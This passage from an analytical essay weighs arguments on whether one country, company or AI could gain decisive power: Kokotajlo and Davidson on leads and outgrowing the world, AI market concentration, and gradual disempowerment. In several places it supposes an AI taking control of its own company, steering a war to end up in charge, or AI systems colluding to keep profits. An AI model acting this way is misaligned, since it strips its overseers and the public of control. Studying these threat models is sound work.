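Kokotajlo returned to the argument in a 2025 exchange with Tom Davidson about Forethought's article on outgrowing the world. He said that if progress ran at 100 times the normal speed, a six-month lead should be worth about 50 years in military terms. He thought the lead could last six months because copying happens at human speed. Engineers who take apart a foreign product need months or years to work out how to make it, however fast its inventors are moving, and by then the product is obsolete. He added that spying would become harder, because a company staffed by AIs has no human employees to recruit as spies.

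Davidson, who wrote the article, saw no reason why AI should speed up invention more than copying. Someone copying a technology starts with clues, such as the product itself, and can use their own AI to study them. He agreed that spying would decline, but thought that selling and publishing had spread more know-how than spying had.

Kokotajlo had been picturing human engineers facing a superintelligent rival, while Davidson assumed that European firms could use Chinese AI about six months behind the American leader. Their views moved closer once they recognized this difference. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff as fast as the one in *AI 2027*, a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers, each much cleverer and thinking four times as fast. He accepted that Germany might then copy too slowly to catch up. But he thought that if software progress later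 levelled off, Germany would get AI about as good as the leader's, perhaps with years of factory building still to come. Kokotajlo expected the factories to multiply too quickly to leave Germany that much time.

Their disagreement is therefore mostly about the speed of takeoff. In the slow takeoff that Kokotajlo assumed in 2019, followers have capable AI of their own, and copying speeds up along with invention. His argument is stronger if software research suddenly accelerates inside one company, but he originally set out to analyse a different scenario.

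### Capturing a larger body from within

Christiano doubted that a company could gain a decisive lead, but he accepted that a major power might. This surprised Kokotajlo, who wondered whether they had misunderstood each other. He had imagined a company gaining control of the American government, not fighting it. The company would do this through lobbying and activism with the help of advanced technology, and perhaps through some "skullduggery". Usually, he imagined, the company's own AI would already have taken control of the company.

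Kokotajlo's favourite precedents are Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who each overthrew an empire of millions with a few hundred Spaniards. Readers commenting on KatjaGrace's summary objected that the conquerors had help from disease and large numbers of local rebels. Kokotajlo answered that an AI could find local allies too, and that a takeover might look like a world war between human factions, with an AI advising one side and somehow ending up in charge.

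If a company can capture a state in this way, it only needs to be far enough ahead to outwit the officials, voters and soldiers who could stop it until the capture is complete, not decades ahead of the world's armies. The conquests of Mexico and Peru are poor guides to the size of that lead, because the attackers came from outside both empires and neither could regulate them. A modern government can inspect, tax and regulate an AI company for years before it becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo was uneasy that his corrected model makes a decisive lead look hard to build, when history is full of sudden upsets in the balance of power.

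## The case that one country or company could outgrow the world

Kokotajlo's argument is about secrets and weapons. Tom Davidson, in a 2025 Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, asks whether the leading country could get a decisive advantage through growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He deliberately leaves out war and says his conclusions are tentative. He thinks the United States or China probably could outgrow everyone else, but only with a large, well-organised effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks a single company is unlikely to do so, though he finds the idea "surprisingly plausible".

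### How a small lead becomes a large one

Steady growth keeps the relative sizes of economies the same, but Davidson expects AI to make larger economies grow faster. He models this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is the number of years since then, and k is a constant that sets how strongly size speeds up growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output.

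Suppose two blocs start at 60 and 40 units of output, k is 1/1200, and the blocs neither trade nor copy each other. The larger bloc initially grows at 5% a year and the smaller one at about 3.3%.

| Years | Larger bloc | Smaller bloc | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 2 |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 19.8 | 6,000 | about 118 | about 51 |

The formula gives the larger bloc infinite output at year 20, so real growth would have to level off before then. The smaller bloc takes ten years to reach 60, where the larger one began, and stays exactly ten years behind from then on, like the second car in Kokotajlo's example of two cars on the motorway ramp. A ten-year lead means about a third more output at 3% growth, and enormously more when output doubles every few months.

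The eventual gap between the blocs therefore depends on how fast growth becomes. Davidson calculates that a country 50% larger than its rival is about 14 years ahead at today's 3% growth. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, which makes the leader 128 times as large. He thinks the stock of machinery might double in weeks with the best possible technology.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates more cautiously that an economy staffed by robots could double its physical output about once a year using the production methods of 2017. The estimate draws on US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another and assumes no new technology, so growth is fast but steady. A two-year head start would give the leader four times its rival's output, and the ratio would then stay at four. To reach 128 times its rival's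 output, a country would need a seven-year head start at that pace, or growth that keeps accelerating. Binder expects the true rate to be higher, because producers would stop using methods designed around human workers.

The leader might not need to be 128 times as large. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast with Davidson and William MacAskill, raises the possibility that twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The figure presumably comes from output having recently taken 30 years to double. But the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's, which is three doublings, and British weapons aren't 90 years behind American ones. A larger economy has much better technology only if the smaller one can't copy it.

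### Trade and the need for a majority

Davidson first considers the objection that trade would let the rest of the world grow as one economy and leave the United States behind. With the same k as before, the rest of the world's economy would go from three times the size of America's to 17 times in 14 years, and the American share of the world economy would fall to about 6%.

Davidson accepts that a leader needs more than half of world output before it can pull away. He doubts that the United States could raise its share from a quarter to a majority by bargaining over trade, since its share would shrink if it refused to trade, and the past hundred years of trade haven't given it a majority. A lead in AI might. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% in 1500 to 8% in 1900. Eightfold growth relative to everyone else's output would take America's share to about 73%, or China's from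 about 20% to two thirds.

Britain's rise over four centuries is weak evidence for this, because it is only one case and Britain also had an empire. A country that starts with 1% of the world economy can also grow a great deal by selling to the other 99%, while one that starts with 25% has far fewer foreign customers for its size.

The United States and its allies already have a narrow majority. Davidson's figures for the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia add up to 50.5%, and without Canada the other five would fall below half. His list leaves out South Korea and Taiwan, so the true figure is somewhat higher, but a bare majority gives little advantage at first. Under the same formula, a bloc with 50.5 units would be less than six months ahead of a united rest of the world with 49.5, and it would not become twice as large until it was growing at about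 200% a year.

### Dependence on foreign suppliers

No country makes everything it needs to grow. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML has learned about chip-printing machines before it could produce more advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade cuts every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, so it could threaten to stop trading and win terms that let it keep outgrowing the rest of the world. Davidson finds it especially plausible that the country could instead withdraw from trade gradually, so that its output grew more slowly for a while but never fell.

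How much a leader is delayed by ending trade depends heavily on when it does so. In the example of the two blocs, cutting the larger one's output to a third at the start would postpone its explosion from year 20 to year 60. The same cut at year 19.8 would delay it by about five months. Davidson makes the more general point that a few weeks of slower growth may seem worth accepting for dominance when the economy doubles every year or even every week. But a leader that waits until then has to keep trading, and its partners can learn from it in the meantime. The losses may also be unequal, since a country that designs chips but can't print them could lose much more than a third of its ability to grow.

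### Why diffusion is the hardest objection to answer

Davidson thinks a bloc with a majority could deal with both problems. He is much less sure that it could stop others from copying its technology.

A leading developer can help its followers just by announcing a new model. When OpenAI presented o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing how the results improved with more computing time, and Davidson thinks this made similar systems much easier to build. A foreign developer can also buy access to the leader's model and train its own model on the answers. Davidson also doesn't think it is realistic to stop another country from getting a single robot and taking it apart.

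The leader's own companies make this harder. Suppose an American firm sells an advanced robot to a German one. Both firms gain, but German industry also learns something about how to make such robots, and the price doesn't account for that. Someone who owned the whole American economy could charge for this knowledge or refuse the sale. Competing firms have no reason to do either, so the government would have to block many deals that make the country richer. Davidson adds that many Americans would dislike shutting out other democracies and making everyone poorer.

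He describes two ways it could still happen. A small group might seize power and use obedient AI systems to run the government and much of the economy, which would let it forbid any sale it disliked. More likely, the United States and its allies would extend their existing limits on chip exports and deny advanced AI to authoritarian countries. A bloc led by China might do the same to the United States and its allies.

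Current American policy would partly hinder an attempt to outgrow the world. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* examines whether AI will separate leading economies from the rest as the Industrial Revolution did, and describes an American strategy of "establishing global dominance through technology exports". Exports earn money and may make customers dependent, but they also spread know-how that such a country would want to keep. The government can restrict exports quickly. Binder mentions that it temporarily put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Halting all profitable exports for years would be much harder than briefly halting sales of one dangerous product.

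### Where the factories would be

Davidson also expects diffusion because AI workers are worth far more when they can direct factories, raw materials and human labor, most of which are outside the United States. He imagines American AI telling workers in Germany how to use their existing machines to build robots. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, and the same would happen in many other countries. He therefore expects most manufacturing to take place abroad even if the United States has a large lead in AI. The US government could ban such deals, but American developers would lose a lot of revenue and might lose the customers to Chinese rivals.

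It is less clear who would profit. German factory owners might keep most of the gains if several AI companies compete for their business, but a single seller could charge monopoly prices. One reader thought superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate and keep the profits even with several sellers. Davidson also wonders whether American firms could gradually buy up the world's factories, or tell their AI systems not to help foreigners copy anything.

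In the comments on the Forethought essay, Kokotajlo agreed that production would spread but didn't think its location would matter much. He argued that European colonisers built factories, mines and railways in Africa, India and the Americas, often through fairly peaceful trade, yet Europe still dominated those places. Davidson found the comparison chilling, but answered that the German government could at least tax the robots' output, and that it or others could spend the money on AI and new machines of their own.

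Kokotajlo replied that if only one company had superintelligence, it would keep its best AI and machines for its own use and sell the second best. Anything other sellers offered would be far worse. Germany might collect a fortune in taxes but find nobody willing to sell it what it needed to catch up.

This is a good reply if the leader has no close rival. If two American developers are about level, each has a reason to offer German firms good AI before the other does, even if those firms use it to copy American products. Davidson pointed out that a lone developer might sell freely too. If it sells AI but makes no robots, it loses nothing when a German customer copies an American robot maker. A developer has a strong reason to refuse to sell only if it owns the inventions its customers would copy.

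Withholding is therefore more plausible for one giant company than for a country. Davidson argued to Kokotajlo that if no single company outgrows the world, it is hard to see why the group that does would include all the other American firms but not ASML or TSMC. The American government would have to restrict trade specifically to create such a group.

AI can also spread slowly even when no one keeps secrets. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) notes that income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. The essay predicts that AI will widen such gaps for a time, because automation needs expensive machines and saves more money where wages are high. In its example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year would save money in Seattle, where the worker it replaces costs $65,000, but lose money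 in Lilongwe, Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

Rich countries as a group could pull away from poor ones this way without planning to. But the same process does little to separate the United States from Germany or Japan, where wages are also high, or from China, which already has many robots in its car factories. These are the economies a leader would most need to outgrow.

### The danger of setting a precedent

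Davidson's last objection starts with 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. Any 51 of them could trade only with each other and outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and after seven such rounds only two people would matter. Someone invited to join the first 51 might foresee this and refuse.

Davidson finds two answers especially convincing. First, a shared ideology such as democracy could unite a bloc against outsiders, and its members might reasonably expect that nothing as powerful would later divide them. Second, if a single country outgrows the world, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away. He also notes that people stage coups despite the example this sets, and that AI might help countries make promises they can't break.

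America's allies would have particular reason to worry. On Davidson's figures, the United States accounts for 25 of the bloc's 50.5 percentage points, so in a second round it would need only Australia to form a majority within the bloc. A shared belief in democracy would have to outweigh the temptation to leave the other allies behind for as long as growth continued.

The answer about governments assumes that the government stays independent of its richest citizens. One reader asked where the government would get the power to oppose them if most people were poor. Binder similarly worries that citizens who neither pay taxes nor serve as soldiers would lose much of their influence over the state. The owners of the machines might then have no need to break away, because they could take over the government.

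### Space and a permanent lead

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson estimates that capturing all of it could raise output about a billionfold, or roughly 30 doublings, if raw materials didn't run short.

Space might make a country dominant if a slight lead let it claim nearly all of its resources. Otherwise, a country with 60% of world output might get only 60% of the solar system's resources and be no more dominant than before. Other countries would also have strong reasons to resist if they expected the leader to use its new resources against them. The leader might avoid this resistance by credibly promising to respect their independence on Earth. Davidson leaves open how such a contest would turn out.

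Even if countries divided the solar system's resources in proportion to their economic output, an existing lead could become permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90% of world output because its technology was better. Technology would eventually reach physical limits and stop improving, and other countries would catch up by copying it. But if the United States had meanwhile claimed 90% of the solar system, its rivals would still have only a tenth of the energy and materials, even with equally good technology.

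This is a plausible account of how a lead might last, but it fits badly with the idea of dominating the world peacefully. Once rivals had good spacecraft, the leader could protect its claims only by keeping those rivals away. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) lists seizing space resources and blocking others from doing the same among the things a superintelligent project might do quickly, along with disarming every other military power.

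Nuclear weapons are a further problem. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Both could answer an attack with nuclear weapons, and a larger economy doesn't change that. Davidson accepted that his essay should have dealt with this. He thought that a country with such a lead in growth would also gain a lead in technology, and that this would probably at some point let it destroy or block a rival's nuclear forces. That may be right, but outgrowing a nuclear power wouldn't be enough to dominate it, because the leader would still have to act against those forces.

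### Whether a company could do it

Davidson thinks a company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It might get ahead by automating its own research, then stay ahead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or even sabotaging other projects. AI would soon do far more of the world's mental work than people, so the monopolist would control almost all of it.

The company would still need machines. Davidson gives it nine months before a rival matches its AI. To grow from $1 trillion of physical capital to more than the rest of the world's $400 trillion in that time, it would have to double its capital nine times, or once a month. Davidson estimates about one doubling a year for the period just after AI reaches human ability. At that pace, the company would have only about $1.7 trillion after nine months. Binder estimates a similar pace for an economy that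 is already automated, but a slower one while people are still building it, with electricity generation taking about four years to double for the first time.

The company has to outgrow the rest of the world before its rivals catch up in AI, because producers learn by producing. If those rivals get equally good AI while they still own most of the world's factories, the next time they double their stock of machinery they will add more than the company has ever made. They will probably learn more from making it too, and then they will have better machines as well as more of them.

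After one reader questioned the estimate, Davidson revised it in the company's favour. His original estimate used the doubling time just after AI reaches human ability. But rivals would catch up only after the leader's rapid software progress had faded, and by then the leader would have much more capable AI and more time to experiment with robots. It could also learn from many small doublings in succession, while the rest of the world went through a single huge one.

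In the version Davidson now finds most plausible, a company has a six-month lead, $250 billion of physical capital, and a robot population that doubles in about a month at first and faster later. To pass $400 trillion in those six months, the company's capital would have to double almost eleven times, or once every 17 days on average. Davidson still thinks, on economic grounds, that the company probably wouldn't outgrow the world, but is less confident than before.

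Kokotajlo is more confident that a company could succeed. It could sell drugs, films and software to pay for minerals and labour, use these to build a robot economy, and stop caring about money once it had outgrown its customers. He thinks there is a 5% to 50% chance that superintelligent AI could design microscopic self-copying machines and build them within three months. Davidson agreed that the chance is above 5%. If this happened, the slow growth of ordinary factories would hardly matter.

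He also thought a small country such as Israel might outgrow the world if it had a six-month lead in a very fast takeoff. But when he worked through an example in which Israel had 5% of the world's compute and the United States had more than ten times as much, he conceded that the United States would catch up quickly. He then simply assumed that Israel stayed six months ahead, but a small country or company would need a way to keep its lead as well as a way to grow.

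Existing companies could also demand a large share of the gains. Davidson's example is ASML, which could wait six months and work with the second-best AI developer if the leader offered too little. Kokotajlo answered that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because ASML keeps important knowledge on machines with no internet connection and in its employees' heads. He also expected that rebuilding what ASML had made from years of its suppliers' output would delay the leader by many months. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest argument was that if the leader could sabotage every other AI project for years, ASML would have nobody else to deal with.

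The company's own government is probably its biggest obstacle. Forethought considers a private company less likely to end up ruling the world than a national or international project, because the company's government starts with far more force, can monitor the company and can take it over. Davidson also thinks the government would have very strong security reasons to step in, since a company with that much industry could use it to make weapons.

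Kokotajlo suggested a way the leading company could avoid having to outgrow the US government and its rivals first. During a crisis, it might persuade Washington to combine all American AI chips in one project to beat China, with the company's own managers or AI in charge. The company would then have the government's protection and its rivals' chips.

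## The case that few AI developers survive

A company might also end up without rivals because nobody else could afford to compete with it. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, examine this danger in the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that businesses adapt to particular jobs. When they circulated a first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had no close competitor. OpenAI and Microsoft, which both sold it, took 69% of the money spent on generative AI that year. By November 2024, 16 developers had built models better than the original GPT-4.

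Korinek and Vipra called the competition among AI developers fierce but thought it could still end in a winner-take-all market, where a small edge brings one firm nearly all the sales. Many online platforms followed this pattern in the early 2000s. A first company attracted many imitators, most of them lost money for years, and companies dropped out until one or a few remained that could charge monopoly prices.

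### Train once, sell many times

A developer pays a huge sum to train a model, a smaller sum to adapt it to each use, and a little every time it answers a request. Training costs the same whether the model has a thousand customers or a billion, so the developer with the most customers pays the least per customer for training. It can charge less than its rivals or spend more on its next model. One model can also check code, plan a holiday and give health advice, which spreads the training cost across many industries. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can supply all of it more cheaply than two could.

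Training costs have also been rising fast. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost about $130 million in 2023, and Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that such spending had roughly tripled every year. At that rate, training a model would cost a trillion dollars around the end of the decade. Korinek and Vipra expect the growth to slow eventually, because no industry can grow faster than the whole economy forever.

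Running a model costs little per answer, but people ask for many answers. *Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, cites an informal estimate that running ChatGPT might cost more every week than training GPT-4 cost in total. AI agents, which take many steps to finish a task, use far more computing still, according to the OECD brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026). These costs rise with the number of customers, so they give a big developer much less of an advantage than the cost of training does.

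### How many developers a market can support

Suppose customers spend R a year on AI models. Developers keep a fraction m of this after paying to run the models but before paying for training, and each must spend F a year to stay competitive. If n equal firms share the market, each has mR/n to cover F. The largest number that can survive is therefore

n = mR / F

With R at $100 billion, m at 50% and F at $10 billion, five firms can survive. A sixth would leave each firm with $8.3 billion, too little to pay for a competitive model.

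What happens next depends on whether F or R grows faster:

| Year | F triples yearly, R doubles | Both double | F doubles yearly, R triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3.3 | 5 | 7.5 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 5 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 5 | 16.9 |

If costs grow faster than sales, the market has room for three firms after one year, two after two years and one after three. After four years, even a monopolist couldn't quite cover its costs, so it would have to raise its prices or spend less on training. Korinek and Vipra also describe costs and sales both growing, but don't predict which will grow faster.

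So far, sales may have grown slightly faster than training costs. Korinek and Vipra put the market at $3 billion in 2023. The analyst Azeem Azhar, in an interview (excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*), estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. Together, these figures imply that sales grew roughly fourfold a year, while training costs grew threefold. But the two sales figures come from different methods, and Azhar's includes payments to companies such as Cursor, which builds coding tools on other firms' models. The training cost estimate also covers the years before 2024.

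A wider definition of the market changes the answer a lot. The Atlanta Fed (2026) estimates from a survey of company plans that private American firms will invest about $280 billion in AI this year, presumably in software, equipment and staff as well as models. With R at $280 billion, the formula gives 14 firms.

The 50% margin in the example is realistic. PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, put Anthropic's gross margin at about 44% in the second quarter of 2026. The research firm Sacra calculates that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, a margin of about 42%. Some of that computing was not used to serve customers, so the margin before training may have been higher.

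F is much harder to estimate. If it were only the $130 million spent on computing for Gemini Ultra, a $100 billion market could support 384 equal firms. But competitors must also fund failed experiments, high salaries and a stock of chips. Azoulay and colleagues put the retail price of the 350,000 Nvidia chips that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 at about $10 billion, though chips last for several years and can serve users as well as train models. The leaders' costs are now far higher. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and still made an operating loss.

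The formula also assumes that all firms are the same size. If one developer has 60% of the sales in the original example, the other firms share $20 billion of margin, which is enough for two of them. The market then supports three firms instead of five.

A price war has a similar effect. If it cuts m to 20%, only two equal firms can survive. They could then raise their prices, which would attract newcomers again unless the newcomers expected another price war as soon as they arrived.

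Developers also choose how much to spend. If the best model wins the most customers, a bigger market gives every firm a reason to spend more on training, so F rises along with R. The number of firms could then stay near five however large the market became. On the other hand, firms with large profits elsewhere can fund a loss-making AI business for years. The five largest American technology companies invested $400 billion in 2025, according to the OECD.

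### What a newcomer lacks

Money may not be enough to enter the market. Azoulay and colleagues start from the economist David Teece's idea that inventors profit when others can't copy them, or when they control the other resources needed to turn an invention into a product. They expect that secrecy won't prevent copying in the long run, but think control of those resources will leave the market to a few developers.

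The clearest evidence that secrets leak is Meta's Llama model. In March 2023, a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted the trained model online. Within a month, universities and small companies had released several improved versions. By the end of the year, 30% of new language models from startups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

Even so, customers kept buying from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Azoulay and colleagues compare this with synthetic insulin, a market that Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate because of their brands and distribution, more than two decades after the key patents expired.

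Chips are the most obvious thing a newcomer lacks. Nvidia had 98% of the market for data-center AI chips in early 2024, by one estimate that Korinek and Vipra cite. Skilled researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and other good researchers, so a new firm has to pay them extra to leave an established one.

Text for training has become harder to get for free. In one survey, 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's software from collecting their articles, while Google and Meta can train on material from their own platforms. Developers can partly replace the missing text with text that other models generate, but this takes more computing. Azoulay and colleagues add that strict safety rules might help the largest firms, which can best afford to follow them. They compare this to Europe's privacy law, which made the markets for some web services more concentrated.

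Users might also strengthen a leader, because their corrections help the developer improve the model, and a better model attracts more users. Korinek and Vipra think this matters less for AI than it did for earlier platforms, because user data isn't the main source of improvement and existing users gain little directly when someone new joins ChatGPT. If each extra batch of data helps less than the one before, a smaller rival may gain more from its next million users than the leader does.

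The research feedback loop could help a leader much more, and sales would help pay for the chips it runs on. Korinek and Vipra think the loop could produce a monopoly if progress didn't become too much harder. A company could then win the market through its research, even if costs and sales alone left room for several firms.

Control of distribution could protect a leading developer whose model is no better than anyone else's. Google and Microsoft have built AI into Gmail and Office, so a rival must persuade people who use those products every day to go elsewhere for AI. Azoulay and colleagues expect most newcomers to build applications on top of the leaders' models and depend on them, much as phone app makers depend on Apple and Google. A newcomer could do well, but its supplier could raise the price or launch a competing product.

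They think the best hope of avoiding this is a "rogue" giant that gives its models away because doing so helps its other businesses. Their candidate was Meta, whose free models could lower costs for everyone else, as Google's Android did for phone makers. But Meta would still own the chips for training the next version and could stop giving its models away.

The economist Joshua Gans replied that he doesn't expect any giant to give everything away. He also doubts anyone knows yet which assets will matter. In the 1990s, he and many others worried that the owners of the telephone and cable lines would probably win the internet economy. Google, which didn't exist when that worry began, won it by helping people find what they wanted in a flood of information. Gans is confident that some company will win AI by solving its biggest problem, but says he has no idea what that problem is.

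Gans's example is a good reason to doubt predictions about which company will dominate, but it's weaker evidence that one company must dominate. He counts Facebook and Apple as winners in other parts of the digital economy, and none of the three companies needed to own the rest of it.

### Prices, shares and switching

In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) tracked what AI software developers and businesses buy, mostly using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one connection. They found that the price of AI as good as the best of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold. The OECD's broader price index, which adjusts for quality, fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026.

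But customers mostly used the improvement to buy better models, so the average price they paid per token (the piece of a word that sellers charge for) hardly changed. Sellers also rarely cut the price of an existing model. Lisk (2026) found in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* that the posted prices of individual models barely moved between August 2025 and February 2026. Developers compete largely by releasing better models at similar prices, which can be very good for customers and still leave developers with healthy margins.

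Cutting prices might not help AI developers pay for training. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10% price cut increases use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run, so revenue stays about the same.

The leading developer has changed often. During 2025, Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share on OpenRouter at some point. None of the ten most popular models in December had existed ten months earlier. According to the OECD, the number of developers offering the best performance available at some price rose from two to eight in three years, and most stayed in that group for only a few months.

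The top of the AI market may already be hard to enter, though the market looks nothing like a settled monopoly. The number of developers selling closed models, which customers can use but not download, stayed at ten from April to December 2025. The number making open-weight models, which anyone can download, reached 75.

OpenRouter probably makes switching look easier than it usually is. It handles only about 1% of the world's spending on running AI models, according to MIT Sloan, and its customers have chosen a service designed for switching. Demirer and colleagues also found that the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, yet most of these firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model. They seem to test alternatives more than they rely on them. A firm that has tested a rival can still leave when its supplier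 raises prices, so even light use of other models puts some pressure on the leader.

Large customers may be the most free to switch AI developers. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for what they use, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). Sacra reports that about 11,900 large customers provided 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. These customers have the resources to compare suppliers, though some will have built a lot of software around one company's models. People who use a chatbot at home are more likely to stay with the one they know, and a monthly subscription discourages them from paying for a second.

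Different customers also want different models. No model led in every use that Demirer and colleagues examined. Programmers paid for models close to the best available, while translation and role-play ran mostly on much weaker ones. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet series took customers mainly from older Sonnet models and had little effect on other companies. Specialised demand like this can keep several developers in business, and it lets each charge its loyal customers a bit more.

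Open-weight models limit what anyone can charge for ordinary work. Any company with enough chips can run them, and some have more than 20 competing sellers. In 2025 open models cost about 90% less than closed models of similar measured ability, yet they never reached 30% of use on OpenRouter. Tech Policy Press reports an estimate by the software organisation Mozilla that open models now account for about a third of the world's AI work but about 4% of the revenue. On those figures, a given amount of work brings in about a twelfth as much with an open model as with a closed one. Customers benefit, but the developers of open models may need another source of money to pay for training.

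Chinese developers have strengthened this competition. Park's *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46%* relays a CNBC investigation which found that their models had at least 30% of business use on OpenRouter in every week from early February 2026 and peaked at 46%, compared with 4.5% in the first half of 2025. Their prices were 60% to 90% below those of American rivals. The wider market has moved more slowly. According to The AI Corner's *A Single Foundation, Every Floor*, 6.1% of AI-using businesses buy from platforms that offer open and Chinese models.

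Overall, the evidence fits an oligopoly (a market with a few large sellers) in which developers still compete hard for customers. That competition could last for years if training costs don't rise faster than sales. It could also end quickly if one developer's AI made its research much faster than everyone else's.

### From market power to political power

If every developer but one failed, the survivor in the original example would have $40 billion a year left after training. That is a lot for a company, but it is a ten-thousandth of the $400 trillion of physical capital that Davidson's imagined company had to outgrow. Governments could also still restrict the survivor, as the US government did when it limited which AI chips Nvidia could sell to China despite Nvidia's near-monopoly.

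Korinek and Vipra are more worried about a later monopoly. If AI could do any mental work, they argue, the market for models would be the entire economy, and whoever controlled that market would gain political as well as economic power. If customers paid one developer a fifth of today's world output of about $100 trillion, and it kept 80% after running costs, it would have $16 trillion a year, more than any government now collects in taxes.

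They don't explain in detail how this money would become power over governments. The monopolist would need customers who couldn't manage without it. A threat to cut off an army or a power company is much weaker if the customer has already downloaded an open-weight model that does the job nearly as well. The monopolist would also need to protect its data centers, because a government can cut their electricity or send police to seize them. To win an open conflict, it would need weapons or the loyalty of people who have them, and its AI would have to keep obeying its leaders throughout.

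A government could prevent this if it acted early. But the OECD warns that dominant firms can lobby to shape the rules that apply to them. A government whose tax office, police and army all ran on one company's models would also struggle to shut that company down. Competition law may be too slow. Korinek and Vipra note that under Europe's Digital Markets Act, a company must meet the size tests for three years before the strictest rules apply to it, and a fast takeoff could be over by then.

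A developer doesn't need a monopoly to dominate either, since one with a fifth of all sales could still build a secret lead in research.

If about five developers survive, a customer or government that one of them refuses can go to another. Each developer also has a strong reason to resist any of the others trying to seize power. These are real protections, but a few company boards would still decide which AI abilities everyone else can buy, and at what price. The developers could all withhold their best models from the same customers or lobby for the same rules. Thousands of other businesses might grow rich by using AI and still depend on these five companies to supply it.

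The number of companies is also a poor guide to how power would be spread among countries. The OECD finds that developers in the United States and China make the overwhelming majority of leading models. If all five survivors were American, a single law could put them under the US government's direction. Other countries could still use the models to become richer, but they would be exposed to price rises and American export controls.

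## The case that power spreads but people still lose it

Suppose that five AI developers survive, the United States and China stay roughly equal in power, and thousands of firms compete in every industry, so that no company, country or AI system can overpower the others. People could still lose control, because the forces that keep AI projects roughly equal to one another don't keep people equal to AI. Yudkowsky made this point to Hanson in 2008, and several writers have since described how it could happen. They worry about disempowerment, in which people lose real influence over the economy, culture and government, whether or not anyone seizes power.

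Two imaginary furniture makers, Ames and Bell, each sell $100 million of furniture a year and spend $95 million making it. Ames keeps human managers to choose suppliers, approve purchases and set prices. Bell hands these decisions to AI. It no longer pays managers to make them or waits for their answers, so its costs fall to $85 million. Bell then cuts its prices by 7%. It takes in $93 million for the same furniture, and its profit rises from $5 million to $8 million. If Ames matches the new prices, it loses $2 million a year, so its owners must copy Bell or eventually close.

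Nobody at either company set out to take decisions away from people. Bell's owners wanted a bigger profit, and their customers wanted cheaper chairs.

### When states and firms stop needing workers

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider what happens to people like Ames's managers afterwards. They argue that governments and companies look after ordinary people largely because ordinary people are useful to them. A government that relies on taxes collects more when its citizens are educated and free to start businesses. A technology company offers high salaries and free meals because its programmers could otherwise leave. Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, spending on schools or free meals no longer brings in any money.

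Drago and Laine expect AI to replace staff in large offices from the most junior upward. Companies would first hire fewer junior staff, then use a recession or a bad quarter as the occasion for layoffs, and later replace senior managers. In a few companies, the board might finally decide that AI does a better job than the chief executive. They call this last stage their most speculative, and accept that regulation, unions and cautious investors could slow the earlier ones.

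The "curse" in their title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler whose money comes from oil or minerals has less reason to build schools. But countries with similar resources have turned out very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocrats who had been in power since the 1970s. Child deaths in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea were still 109 per thousand in 2010.

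The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who made this comparison, argue that rulers share the money when they fear a revolt. Drago and Laine reply that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear, and that a ruler who gives in to a threat can go back to repression later.

Norway is the most encouraging case. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil, and its national investment fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not. Today's rich democracies would also start with working courts and elections, so this evidence gives them more reason for hope than Drago and Laine's gloomy forecast does.

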